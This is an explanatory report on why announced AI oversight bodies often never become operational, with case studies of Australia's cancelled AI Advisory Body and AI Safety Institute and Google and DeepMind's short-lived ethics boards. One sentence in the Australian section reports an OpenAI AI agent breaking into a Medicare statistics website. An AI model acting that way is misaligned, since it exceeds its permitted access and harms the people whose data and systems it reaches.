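# Why announced AI oversight bodies often never become operational

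## What an oversight body is and what it needs before it can act

Since the late 2010s, governments and technology companies have announced many councils, institutes and boards to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), with very different results. Australia's government spent 15 months selecting members for an AI Advisory Body, then cancelled it before appointing any, according to Information Age's *Govt spent $200k on AI group before axing it*. Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics on 4 April 2019, nine days after announcing it, as TIME and Engadget's *Google dissolves newly formed AI ethics board* (2019) reported. Britain's AI Security Institute tests powerful AI models before their release but has no legal right to demand access to them, a gap that MPs identified in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

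An oversight body is a board, council, institute or authority whose job is to examine or constrain how others develop or use AI. A company's own ethics board qualifies if it examines management's decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses a looser definition, "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior", which a discussion group could satisfy.

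Many oversight bodies are advisory, which means they can recommend action but cannot order it. A body's name does not show whether it is advisory. The definition of an advisory committee in the U.S. Code (2010) covers boards, commissions, councils, panels and task forces whose purpose is to advise the president or federal agencies. POGO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a paper from a Washington watchdog group, points out that federal officials then decide whether to act on the advice.

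Formal authority consists of the powers that a law, order, charter or contract gives a body on paper. Exercised authority is something that has to have happened: the people under oversight made a documented decision differently because of the body. A body can have either without the other. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on what stays up on Facebook and Instagram, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other AI ethics board whose decisions were binding. Yet they also credit an internal committee at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, which had no such power, with a key role in how the lab released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. (The source for that is DeepMind's own blog, so it deserves some caution.)

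### Six steps from press release to lasting authority

Between the press release and lasting authority lie six steps, each of which leaves a different kind of trace.

| Step | What has happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A government or company has publicly committed itself to creating the body | Press release, speech, budget paper |
| Constituted | Members hold appointments and a written mandate is in force | Appointment notice, plus a charter or terms of reference |
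| Resourced | The body has staff and money to match its task | Budget line, staff count, accounts |
| Informed | The body sees the systems, documents or data that it oversees | A document request that the developer met, or a completed test of an unreleased model |
| Heeded | The people under oversight changed a decision because of the body | The plan before the advice, the decision after it, and a stated reason for the difference |
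| Tested | The body kept its powers through a conflict with its creator or a change of leadership | The same mandate, budget and access before and after |

A body that has members, a mandate, resources and information is operational. It can do its job, whether or not anybody listens.

Australia's AI Review Committee, which looks at the government's own use of AI and is separate from the cancelled body, shows the first two steps in sequence. When iTnews published *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*, the committee had a planned launch in early 2026, a promise of full operation by late 2026, and no members. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) named six members, all from within government. An appointment notice is not enough evidence without a mandate, however, and iTnews had reported that officials were still preparing the terms of reference. A US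 federal advisory committee's mandate is easy to check. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a committee cannot meet or act until it has filed a charter describing its mission and duties, and copies go to Congress and the Library of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023).

How much money an oversight body needs depends on its job. The British AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while Australia's new AI Safety Institute will run on a fraction of what its counterparts abroad receive, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. An American committee of fruit and vegetable growers spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on flights to Washington, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. That was probably enough to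 tell the Department of Agriculture what growers wanted, but it would not pay for much testing of an advanced AI model. The source of the money also matters. A company that pays its overseers directly can use the payments as leverage, which is why Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding.

Being informed is perhaps the step that observers most easily overlook, since a board can meet regularly and still know very little. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company might withhold facts from its ethics board, delay them, or bury them in long documents. Staff on an internal board can at least ask colleagues, but an external body has only what is public and what the company chooses to share, unless it holds information rights, meaning an enforceable entitlement to see systems, documents or data. The British institute has no such rights, and its experience shows that a body can complete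 a step and later lose it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

Proof that anyone heeded an oversight body is much harder to find. Companies change their plans for many reasons, and they may credit a board with a decision they had already made or deny it credit for one it forced. Counting a body's output does not prove its influence either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests. This shows that the institute is working, but a vulnerability is evidence of influence only once a developer has fixed it or held back a model because of it. The most persuasive evidence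 is a dated record of a company's plan, the body's objection, and the company's later change of plan.

Few AI oversight bodies have existed long enough for anyone to test them. The British institute survived the 2024 change of government, which is some evidence of durability, but it had no legal powers to lose. The 17-day interruption is also weak evidence, because the pressure came from a foreign government rather than the institute's creator.

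### Legal forms, and who can end them

How much conflict a body can survive depends largely on who has the legal right to end it.

An oversight body is most secure when a statute creates it, because a minister or president cannot repeal a statute alone. In the United States, an executive order cannot terminate an advisory committee that Congress has created, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committees created by executive order are less secure, because the president can end one by rescinding the order. Committees that an agency sets up for itself are weaker still, because senior agency leaders can eliminate them, as the American Institute of Physics noted in its science policy news. A ministerial decision in a parliamentary system is similarly weak, because the next minister can drop what a predecessor announced without asking the legislature.

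Even a statute does not guarantee a functioning committee. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, an advisory committee expires after two years unless the president or the responsible official renews it or, where Congress created it, a law provides otherwise. A committee that Congress exempts from expiry must still get a charter approved every two years, and the government classes one without a charter as "administratively inactive". A hostile administration could therefore leave a committee legally in existence but unable to act. It can also leave a committee without members. Bloomberg Law found that the Department of Homeland Security had formally terminated three panels in 2025 and left about a dozen others with no members.

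American regulators, which exercise executive power rather than only advise, have a further legal weakness. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause". The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that courts had initially applied broadly to protect members of multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But on the same day the Court let a Federal Reserve governor keep her seat while her case continues, citing the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026). A president could thus replace the leaders of an American AI regulator at will, even if its statute,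 budget and name stayed the same.

British labels need some care too. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* describes three kinds of "arm's-length" body:

- An executive agency has its own identity but legally remains part of a department.
- A non-departmental public body works at a distance from ministers, within a framework that they set.
- A non-ministerial department, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, has no minister of its own and answers to Parliament through sponsoring ministers.

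A department that wants to close a body early must first consult a team in the Cabinet Office, which is an administrative requirement. Whether ministers also need Parliament's consent depends on whether a statute created the body, which readers cannot tell from its label alone.

Oversight bodies inside companies are usually less secure. Schuett and colleagues observe that senior management or the directors can disband an internal ethics board whenever they like, and that its members are employees who may suffer for giving unwelcome advice. Powers written into a company's charter, the legal document that establishes it, are harder to remove because an amendment generally needs the votes of directors and shareholders. However, these may be the people the body is meant to restrain.

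A company can also put the body outside itself, for example through a trust. Trustees control the money and must use it for a stated purpose, and the trust's terms determine who can change it or wind it up. Meta pays into a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the members of the Oversight Board. This makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a single unwelcome ruling, although Meta chose the trustees and could decline to pay again when the money runs out.

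The other way is a plain contract between the company and an independent organisation. It lasts as long as its terms provide and can make the body's decisions binding, but the worst legal consequence of defying a decision is liability for breach of contract, which a rich company might choose to accept. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to even that much constraint.

### Five ways of falling short

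The word "failed" lumps together five outcomes with different causes.

Some bodies are never constituted, like Australia's cancelled one. Others exist but lack the staff, money or even members they need to operate. These shortages are easy to miss because nobody has to announce them. One example from outside AI is the committee that advises the US Environmental Protection Agency on children's health. The agency asked for nominations in August 2025, and the committee members' terms expired in February 2026, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group.

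A body's creator may also strip it of powers while leaving its name and staff in place. Establishing this requires comparing the old mandate with the new one, because a change of name is not evidence either way. The creator may also dissolve the body outright, as Google did with its council. Finally, a body may be fully operational but ignored by the people it oversees. In 2022, Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, did not consult its AI ethics board before announcing that it would develop Taser-equipped drones for schools, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

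One body can go through several of these outcomes, and their order matters. Axon's board effectively ceased to exist after the resignations, so classifying it as "dissolved" would mistake the result for the cause.

Closing an oversight body is not always a failure, because it may have finished its work or the work may have moved elsewhere. When the US National Institutes of Health dissolved more than two dozen boards that reviewed grant applications, temporary panels took over much of the reviewing, though they lack the transparency and balance that the law requires of formal committees. Australia's government also says that its new AI Safety Institute supersedes the advisory body. Whether a replacement does the same job depends on its powers and independence, which are seldom clear from a press release.

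### Why nobody can put a number on "often"

The cases that people know about are not a random sample of AI oversight bodies. When a famous company's ethics council collapses within days, newspapers around the world report it. When an internal committee quietly persuades an engineering team to delay a product, there is usually nothing to report, and the company may have reasons to keep it that way. Dramatic failures are therefore almost certainly over-represented. (Quiet failures go missing as well. Most of the American committee closures in 2025 happened with little or no public information, by Bloomberg Law's account.)

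A complete register would solve the problem, and the US government has something close to one for its roughly 1,000 federal advisory committees, which cover subjects from vaccines to table grapes. Bloomberg Law used this database to calculate that about 160 of them, or 15%, closed in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. This rate cannot be used as the failure rate of AI oversight bodies, because it covers advisory committees in general, in one country, in an exceptional year.

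Even official registers are incomplete. The Union of Concerned Scientists found in 2026 that the American database did not cover terminations after 2024, so it made its own count, although Bloomberg Law had earlier obtained preliminary figures for 2025 from the same source. The Australian Department of Finance's *AGOR update as at 7 July 2025* (2025) added six "previously unreported" bodies to the national register, one dating from December 2022. Britain published no government-wide directory in 2010 or 2011.

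The closest thing to a register of AI bodies is the OECD's policy navigator, a repository of initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. It is useful for finding bodies but not for counting failures. Its entry for the British institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), has an "added" date of July 2026, more than two and a half years after the institute opened, though that may only be because the website was rebuilt. A more basic problem is that registers of public bodies generally list only bodies that exist or once existed. A council that a minister announces and then drops before appointing anyone has no creation date to record, and these registers don't cover corporate boards.

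The cases support the claim that AI oversight bodies have stalled repeatedly, in several countries and in both government and business, and they show how it happened. But without a count of all announced bodies, nobody can work out from these cases what share stall.

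## Australia's AI Advisory Body, cancelled before anyone was appointed

Australia's AI Advisory Body is unusually well documented because the Senate ordered the government to release records about the selection of the body's members, including emails between the minister's office and the industry department.

### From a temporary group to a shortlist of 12

In early 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed 12 experts in law, ethics and technology to help design "mandatory guardrails", meaning legal requirements for AI in high-risk settings. The group first met on 2 February and had a mandate only until 30 June, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024). Paul Fletcher, the opposition's digital economy spokesman, asked how anyone could expect serious policy advice from such a short-lived body.

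A permanent body would have met that objection. The government promised one in the May 2024 budget to build on the temporary group's work, with independent advice from business, universities and civil society (Startup Daily, *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan*, 2025). AAP reported at the time that the body's first job would be to identify high-risk uses of AI.

*AI body suddenly scrapped after 15 months spent finding experts* (Evans, 2026) refers to a "$21.6 million AI Advisory Body", but that sum covered more than the body, so cancelling it did not save the full amount. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* page lists A$21.6 million for a measure that established the advisory body and moved the National AI Centre, which promotes responsible AI use among businesses, into the department. Digital Health CRC's *May 2024 Budget Wrap* (2024) lists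 the measure with the same two purposes, as part of an A$39.9 million package, though the two sources differ on whether the period is four or five years. Neither gives the advisory body's share, which was probably the smaller one because a panel of part-time advisers needs little beyond fees, travel and a secretariat.

Choosing the members cost A$188,337, which paid for advertising, recruitment, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the process. The department narrowed about 270 candidates to 12 nominees, and in February 2025 Husic asked the 12 for the paperwork needed to appoint them.

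They then heard almost nothing for six months. Labor won a federal election in May, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic as industry minister. On 7 August one of Ayres's advisers emailed the department to ask when it would tell the candidates about "the minister's decision". The department proposed telling everyone who had applied. Evans found that the minister's office agreed to tell the 12 nominees but directed officials not to tell the other 264 applicants.

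The public learned of the cancellation in December, without a government announcement. In reply to a written question from Jane Hume, an opposition senator, the department had said that "appointments to the AI advisory body will not proceed". The opposition's industry spokesman publicised the answer on 9 December, in a press release that complained of businesses being left "voiceless" (Hawke (2025), in *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI*). A week earlier, the government had published a National AI Plan that did not mention the body.

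### Four explanations for the cancellation

The minister's office had prepared answers for officials to give if nominees asked why the body was not going ahead. They were to say that the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" made it prudent to reconsider how the government obtained expert advice. If asked why the decision had taken 15 months, they were to describe a "rigorous and comprehensive process to identify candidates". Nominees were also told by email that the decision was no reflection on them, according to Information Age.

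This explanation is weak. AI was already changing quickly when the government funded the body in 2024, and rapid change is at least as good a reason to hurry the appointments as to abandon them. The talking points are also poor evidence of motive, because their purpose was to manage complaints.

The change of minister fits the dates better. Ayres had neither promised the body nor chosen the shortlist he inherited, and he cancelled the body within three months. But the delay began under Husic, who had the names in February and remained minister until May. Australian governments by convention avoid significant appointments during an election campaign, which may explain part of the delay but does not explain all of it. The party and the prime minister stayed the same, so this was not a new government cancelling its opponents' projects.

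The policy that the body was meant to serve had changed. Husic's guardrails would have needed legislation, possibly a standalone AI Act, and somebody would have had to decide which uses of AI counted as high-risk. Once the government lost interest in the guardrails, the body's first task had little purpose. This is probably the best single explanation for the cancellation, but it is incomplete. The body's remit also included AI's opportunities, and a government that prefers light regulation still needs advice. The opposition objected to the cancellation because business had lost a way to be heard.

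The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, helped change that policy. It urged ministers to pause work on the guardrails and to pass new AI laws only as a "last resort", and it estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. Its reported advice was about legislation and did not include scrapping an expert panel, so its influence on the advisory body was likely indirect.

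None of these pressures would have ended the body so quietly if a law had required the appointments. A budget measure provides money for a purpose but does not oblige a minister to appoint anyone, so Ayres did not need a vote in Parliament or a public announcement. A statute would have forced him to either seek its repeal or leave seats visibly empty. The lack of a law explains why Ayres could stop so easily and why four months passed before voters heard about it, though not why he wanted to stop.

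### The government's defence and Toby Walsh's objection

The government says it replaced the advisory body with something better. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) announced the institute on 25 November 2025 as a unit inside the industry department that would assess AI systems, publish research and advise on where laws might need updating. A spokesperson for Ayres later said that this "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the advisory body, and that the institute could test and monitor AI itself instead of relying "solely" on outside experts.

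A team of engineers can test an AI model, but twelve experts who meet a few times a year cannot, and Britain's institute had already shown that a government could build such a team. But Australia's institute does a different job from the body it replaced. Startup Daily notes that it has no permanent panel of outsiders. Its advice therefore comes from public servants who answer to the minister. An outside panel can embarrass a minister by disagreeing in public, which civil servants rarely do.

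The order of events also counts against the word "superseded". In August, according to the talking points that Evans quotes, the government told officials to explain the cancellation to the nominees by citing its economic roundtables and the submissions to various inquiries as alternative sources of expertise. The institute came more than three months later, though the government may already have been planning it.

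Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who sat on the temporary expert group, had a different complaint. He feared that Australia was missing a narrow window to regulate AI before the harm was done, and would repeat its mistakes with social media, "possibly on steroids". He welcomed the institute, responding to its announcement with "Bravo!", according to Information Age, but he was worried about the absence of rules. Neither an advisory panel nor a testing unit could have made rules, though a panel of independent experts would have been well placed to keep asking for them.

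### What the AI Safety Institute had done by late 2026

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said in a notice that the institute would be operational in early 2026, but its first head, Kate Conroy, did not start until May 2026. ABC News (2026) described her as the institute's first confirmed member. Conroy is a philosopher who had worked on rules for AI in the Queensland government and the air force, and she kept a role leading the air force's work on responsible AI. That month, the department would not give an opening date and said only that the institute would be "operational soon".

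By July, Australia's AI Safety Institute was studying the risks that arise when AI agents interact, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It was also working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on how to make AI systems act in line with their users' goals, according to Weatherall (2026) in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. The AI Safety Institute's website mentions in-house technical specialists, but not how many there are, and memorandums of understanding with leading AI companies.

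There is less evidence of testing. The same website describes several joint exercises with institutes abroad, which tested how AI models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud. It credits these to "Australia" and to Australian researchers, so they do not show what the institute's own staff have tested. It describes no test of an unreleased model by the institute alone. There is therefore not enough evidence to say that the institute has reached the "informed" step, although the agreements with companies could produce some.

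Money is one constraint. The institute gets A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. By Weatherall's figures, Singapore's equivalent gets around A$11 million a year and Canada's around A$10 million (A$50 million over five years). A budget table in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* shows A$7.9 million a year continuing from 2029–30, which gives the institute some security. Walsh told ABC News that the big challenge would be to provide "meaningful support and advice" with such funding. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the member of parliament Kate Chaney blamed the small budget for Australia's lack of access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with serious implications for cybersecurity. Britain's institute had been able to test it.

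More money would not give the institute legal powers, however. Its published functions include no power to demand models or documents or to impose fines. Existing regulators enforce the law and the institute gives them technical help, although Ayres and Charlton's promise that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law" sounded like enforcement. Before the launch, the newsletter webcam said in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that the institute "has no real powers".

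On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The stolen information has since become public, and officials described the impact on their systems as minor. But an AI safety institute would surely want to study such an event, and the institute had no power to make OpenAI report it.

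### A committee of officials and a promised regulator

While the institute was getting started, the government also appointed the six members of the AI Review Committee, including Conroy and the privacy commissioner. All six already held government posts, so the committee didn't need the kind of public search that had taken up so much of the advisory body's 15 months. This made the committee much easier to set up, but it also meant that no one from outside government was on it.

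The AI Review Committee's advice is non-binding. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026), agencies can bring it a proposed use of AI that still rates as high-risk after safeguards, or one that they consider especially sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review serious incidents, but only after the agency has finished its own response. Agencies remain responsible for identifying and assessing their own risks, so an agency that underestimates a project's risk might never bring it to the committee. The government planned to publish the terms of reference only after the first meeting in late June, and had not yet done so by 30 June, according to Gliddon's *Australian government establishes committee to oversee agency AI use* (2026).

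The policy that had led to the advisory body's cancellation was changing again. In July 2026, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised national AI standards, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expected to legislate early in 2027. The standards dealt largely with data centres and the training of AI models. On 10 November, after the Medicare breach, the government went further and announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce legal standards on the developers of the most advanced models, with "significant" penalties for those that fail to comply. Companies would have to submit their models to independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and the regulator would work alongside the institute, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

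Those powers would go well beyond the advisory body's, which could only have offered advice. But as of November, the regulator had reached only the first of the six steps, and the government had not yet specified the penalties.

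## Google and DeepMind: two outside boards and a failed plan for independence

Australia's minister could drop an advisory body because no law required him to appoint one. The founders of London-based DeepMind had tried to avoid that kind of weakness by insisting on an ethics and safety board as a condition of selling the company to Google in January 2014. Google reportedly paid between $400 million and $650 million. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, was the keenest on the board, according to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the laboratory, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

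### An ethics board that met once

The two companies put the promise in an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which they signed in the year before the sale, according to a 2019 profile in The Economist's magazine *1843* cited by 9to5Google. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, "whenever it may be created".

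That is a lot of formal authority for a company to give up, but it applied to a technology that did not exist. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said with a laugh in an interview quoted by 9to5Google that its systems were still playing Atari games. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell who would decide whether AGI had arrived, or whether the board had any say over Google's use of DeepMind's work before then. The board's purpose was also unclear. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether it was "a basic preventative measure" or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

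The board met on 14 August 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended with its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also attended, as did the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to human survival. Suleyman warned them that AI would destroy jobs and that the public would blame Google. Schmidt and Page thought the worry was overblown, and the board never met again.

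Mallaby's account puts much of the blame on Musk and Hoffman. In a passage that *Book review* quotes, he writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and "then used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. Four months after the meeting, Musk helped launch OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014 and was still bitter about losing it, so he was a strange choice for a confidential briefing. (This is how events looked from Hassabis's side. Musk has long said that he wanted a counterweight to Google.)

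The quarrel explains why nobody would have invited Musk back, but not why the board stopped meeting. Google could have replaced two members and tried again, but it probably had little reason to. Its most senior executives had been present and did not share Suleyman's worries, and the terms journalists have described include no timetable for meetings.

Secrecy made the board easy to neglect. DeepMind refused to name the members, and the public still did not know who they were in December 2016 (Nature World News, 2016). When an interviewer asked Suleyman what gave Google the right to choose them without oversight, he replied that he had said the same thing to Page. Google was also building a team of academics, lawyers and economists to work on the subject, but it had only three or four people.

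Withholding board members' names can help protect them from lobbying and abuse, but it also prevents outsiders from asking them when they last met. One former employee told Business Insider in 2021 that the board had never convened. That is wrong if the SpaceX meeting counts, but it suggests that DeepMind's own staff saw little of the body that was supposed to control their most important invention.

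### Project Mario and what Google could refuse

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate business. DeepMind's leaders spent the next several years negotiating for independence, an effort later codenamed Project Mario. According to an excerpt from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, they proposed a nine-member board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent directors.

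A majority on such a board takes five of nine votes, so Alphabet's three directors and DeepMind's three would each have needed two of the three independents to outvote the other side. The independents would therefore have settled any dispute in which both companies' directors voted as a bloc. Who chose them would have mattered a great deal, because a company that picked all three would effectively have had six seats.

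However, board seats alone would not have secured DeepMind's independence. Under British company law, a company's sole shareholder can normally remove its directors and rewrite its articles of association, the rules by which it is run. Alphabet would also have had to give up those rights in a way it could not simply reverse.

Later versions of the plan addressed this by changing who owned DeepMind. Business Insider reported that the laboratory's leaders told staff in 2017 that it would become a "global interest company", a label with no legal meaning. They later tried to make it a company limited by guarantee, a form without shareholders that British charities often use. Alphabet would keep paying for the research and get an exclusive licence to the results, on condition that it did not use them for weapons or surveillance. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called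 DeepMind* that a partial spin-out was another option.

Every version of the plan needed Alphabet's consent. For the nine-seat board, Alphabet would have had to accept new articles of association and agree on the independent members. For a spin-out, it would have had to give up shares it had paid for. The company limited by guarantee was the most demanding option, because Alphabet would have had to hand over the business, commit to years of funding and accept limits on how it used the results.

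DeepMind's leaders had little bargaining power with Google. They could threaten to leave, but The New York Times reported that when they tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their pay and their staff's, and they stayed. DeepMind also depended on Google's money. Its 2019 accounts show a loss of £477 million, and Google's corporate group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

Alphabet had some good reasons to refuse. It was covering DeepMind's losses, and its shareholders might reasonably have asked why they should fund a laboratory they did not control. Also, three independent directors might not have understood the research well enough to judge a dispute about it.

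Google called off the talks in late April 2021. The Wall Street Journal made the decision public a month later in *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. According to Singh, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Such a board may well catch mistakes that a product team has missed, but like other internal boards, it is badly placed to resist senior management.

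The idea was workable. Anthropic later gave an independent trust the right to elect most of its directors, but its founders did so while they still controlled the company. DeepMind's founders sought comparable protection from Google, which already owned theirs. The best time to ask was before the sale. They did get a board then, but its main power depended on an invention that might be decades away.

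Hassabis has since argued that a governance board probably would not do the right thing under real pressure, and he has more confidence in trust between people and in having a say in decisions. The SpaceX meeting gives his view some support, but later events at Google give it less. In February 2025 the company removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider.

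The licence DeepMind had sought would have given it legal grounds to object to some of those uses. But DeepMind depended on one customer for its money, so it might have renegotiated instead of objecting.

In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Google did not appoint a successor. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations from California, reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputes that power is moving to California. It says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy, which may be true, but Google can withdraw that autonomy.

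Hassabis has also proposed oversight from outside the AI companies. Under his 2026 plan, leading laboratories would give a standards body their models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on the plan, judges it far better than nothing but not sufficient. It quotes Eli Tyre asking whether the body would ever see a model that a company never released and used only to build more powerful ones, a question that goes back to the concerns of 2014.

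### The health panel that published its criticisms

DeepMind had meanwhile tried a much more open form of oversight for its health unit. The unit worked with the Royal Free, a National Health Service trust in London, on Streams, an app that alerts clinicians when a patient's vital signs or blood results are abnormal. In 2016, DeepMind responded to concerns about how the project handled patients' data by setting up an Independent Review Panel, according to Research Professional News.

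The panel differed from the ethics board in almost every practical respect, and by the six steps it was operational. Its membership was public, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired it. It published reports in 2017 and 2018, commissioned outside tests of the unit's security, and pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its relationship with Alphabet.

The panel's influence is harder to establish. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Later improvements could therefore be due to the panel, which had no legal powers, or to DeepMind's concern about the regulator, which did.

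On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that it was transferring its health unit to Google, which would help it expand the Streams app. The transfer ended the panel. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British business and the app was now going global. That was a fair reason to change the panel's membership or remit, but a weak one for having no panel, because a larger owner with many more uses for health data gave patients more to worry about. Nothing obliged Google to keep the panel, so the reviews could end without Google dismissing a critical reviewer or disputing a finding.

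### The council that never met

Four months later, Google announced its own outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), to advise on hard cases under its AI principles. Google had published those principles in response to a 2018 employee revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* describes the council as an attempt to avoid another such backlash, with members who could ask, for example, whether Google should help to improve military drones.

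Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) introduced eight members on 26 March. Among them were Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The members were to serve for the rest of 2019 and meet four times, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. The announcement did not mention any right for the council to see documents or any duty for Google to respond to its advice.

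*What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, by the AI researcher and council member Joanna Bryson, is the best evidence of what the council might have done. Bryson writes that Google intended to have the council "stress test" a draft policy on face recognition for a whole day of its first meeting. The Google staff she spoke to seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Google had said in December 2018 that it would not sell general-purpose face recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, so the council would have been commenting on a decision that was still open.

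This makes the council look more useful than many of its critics assumed. But Bryson estimated that a day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from the members, which implies about four days a year for all of Google's AI. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) lists other subjects on the council's agenda, including AI's usefulness to authoritarian states, algorithms that treat groups of people differently, and military work. A serious look at any one of these could have filled the four days. Bryson could describe what Google intended to ask the council, but not whether it would have listened to the answers.

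Within days, Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew from the council, saying it was not the right forum for him. Google employees petitioned to remove James over her positions on gay and transgender people. Time reported hundreds of signatures, while Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* refers to thousands and says staff also objected to the Heritage Foundation's scepticism about climate change. Gibbens's appointment revived the argument over military contracts, and campaigners asked whether the defence industry could influence the council, according to an Agence France-Presse report in South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board*.

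On 4 April Google added an editor's note to the top of its original announcement. Google wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that the company would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

### Bad choices, or a council that cost nothing to close?

Google's choice of members is the obvious explanation, and the timing supports it. The council had not yet given any advice, so the dispute was about who sat on it. Bryson recalls that Google wanted people who knew things it did not, who differed widely from one another, and who would speak bluntly but still listen. Those criteria are sensible for a private discussion, but they don't cover whether Google's employees, or the people its products affect, would accept the members as fit to judge ethical questions. Google should have expected objections, because its staff had forced it out of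 a Pentagon contract the year before.

This explanation cannot account for Google's decision to close the whole council. Google could have dropped James, kept her and accepted a few more resignations, or postponed the April meeting while it consulted its staff. If the members were the only problem, it could also have appointed a better council later, but it appears never to have created a comparable one. The explanation also fits DeepMind's health panel poorly, since that panel ended without any public fight over its members.

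Google had created the council with a blog post and could end it by editing the same post. As far as outsiders know, no contract guaranteed the members their one-year terms, no trust held money for them, and nobody else had to agree to the closure. If Google had kept the council, removing James would have angered conservatives who already accused the company of bias, and retaining her would have prolonged the staff revolt. Closing it meant a few days of embarrassment, which Google was already suffering.

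But the fact that Google could easily close ATEAC does not explain why it did. Google had the same power on 26 March, when it introduced the members, and a council that meets four times a year is hardly a burden. The health panel had no obvious protection against closure either, and it lasted two years. Without the petition, ATEAC would probably have held its April meeting and might well have completed its year.

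The crisis therefore came in the first week because of the choice of members, but the council's design is why it did not survive. Design probably matters more for making an oversight body last, because better selection only postpones the problem. A council that does its job will eventually give advice that somebody powerful dislikes, and at that point Google could have closed a council of universally admired members just as easily.

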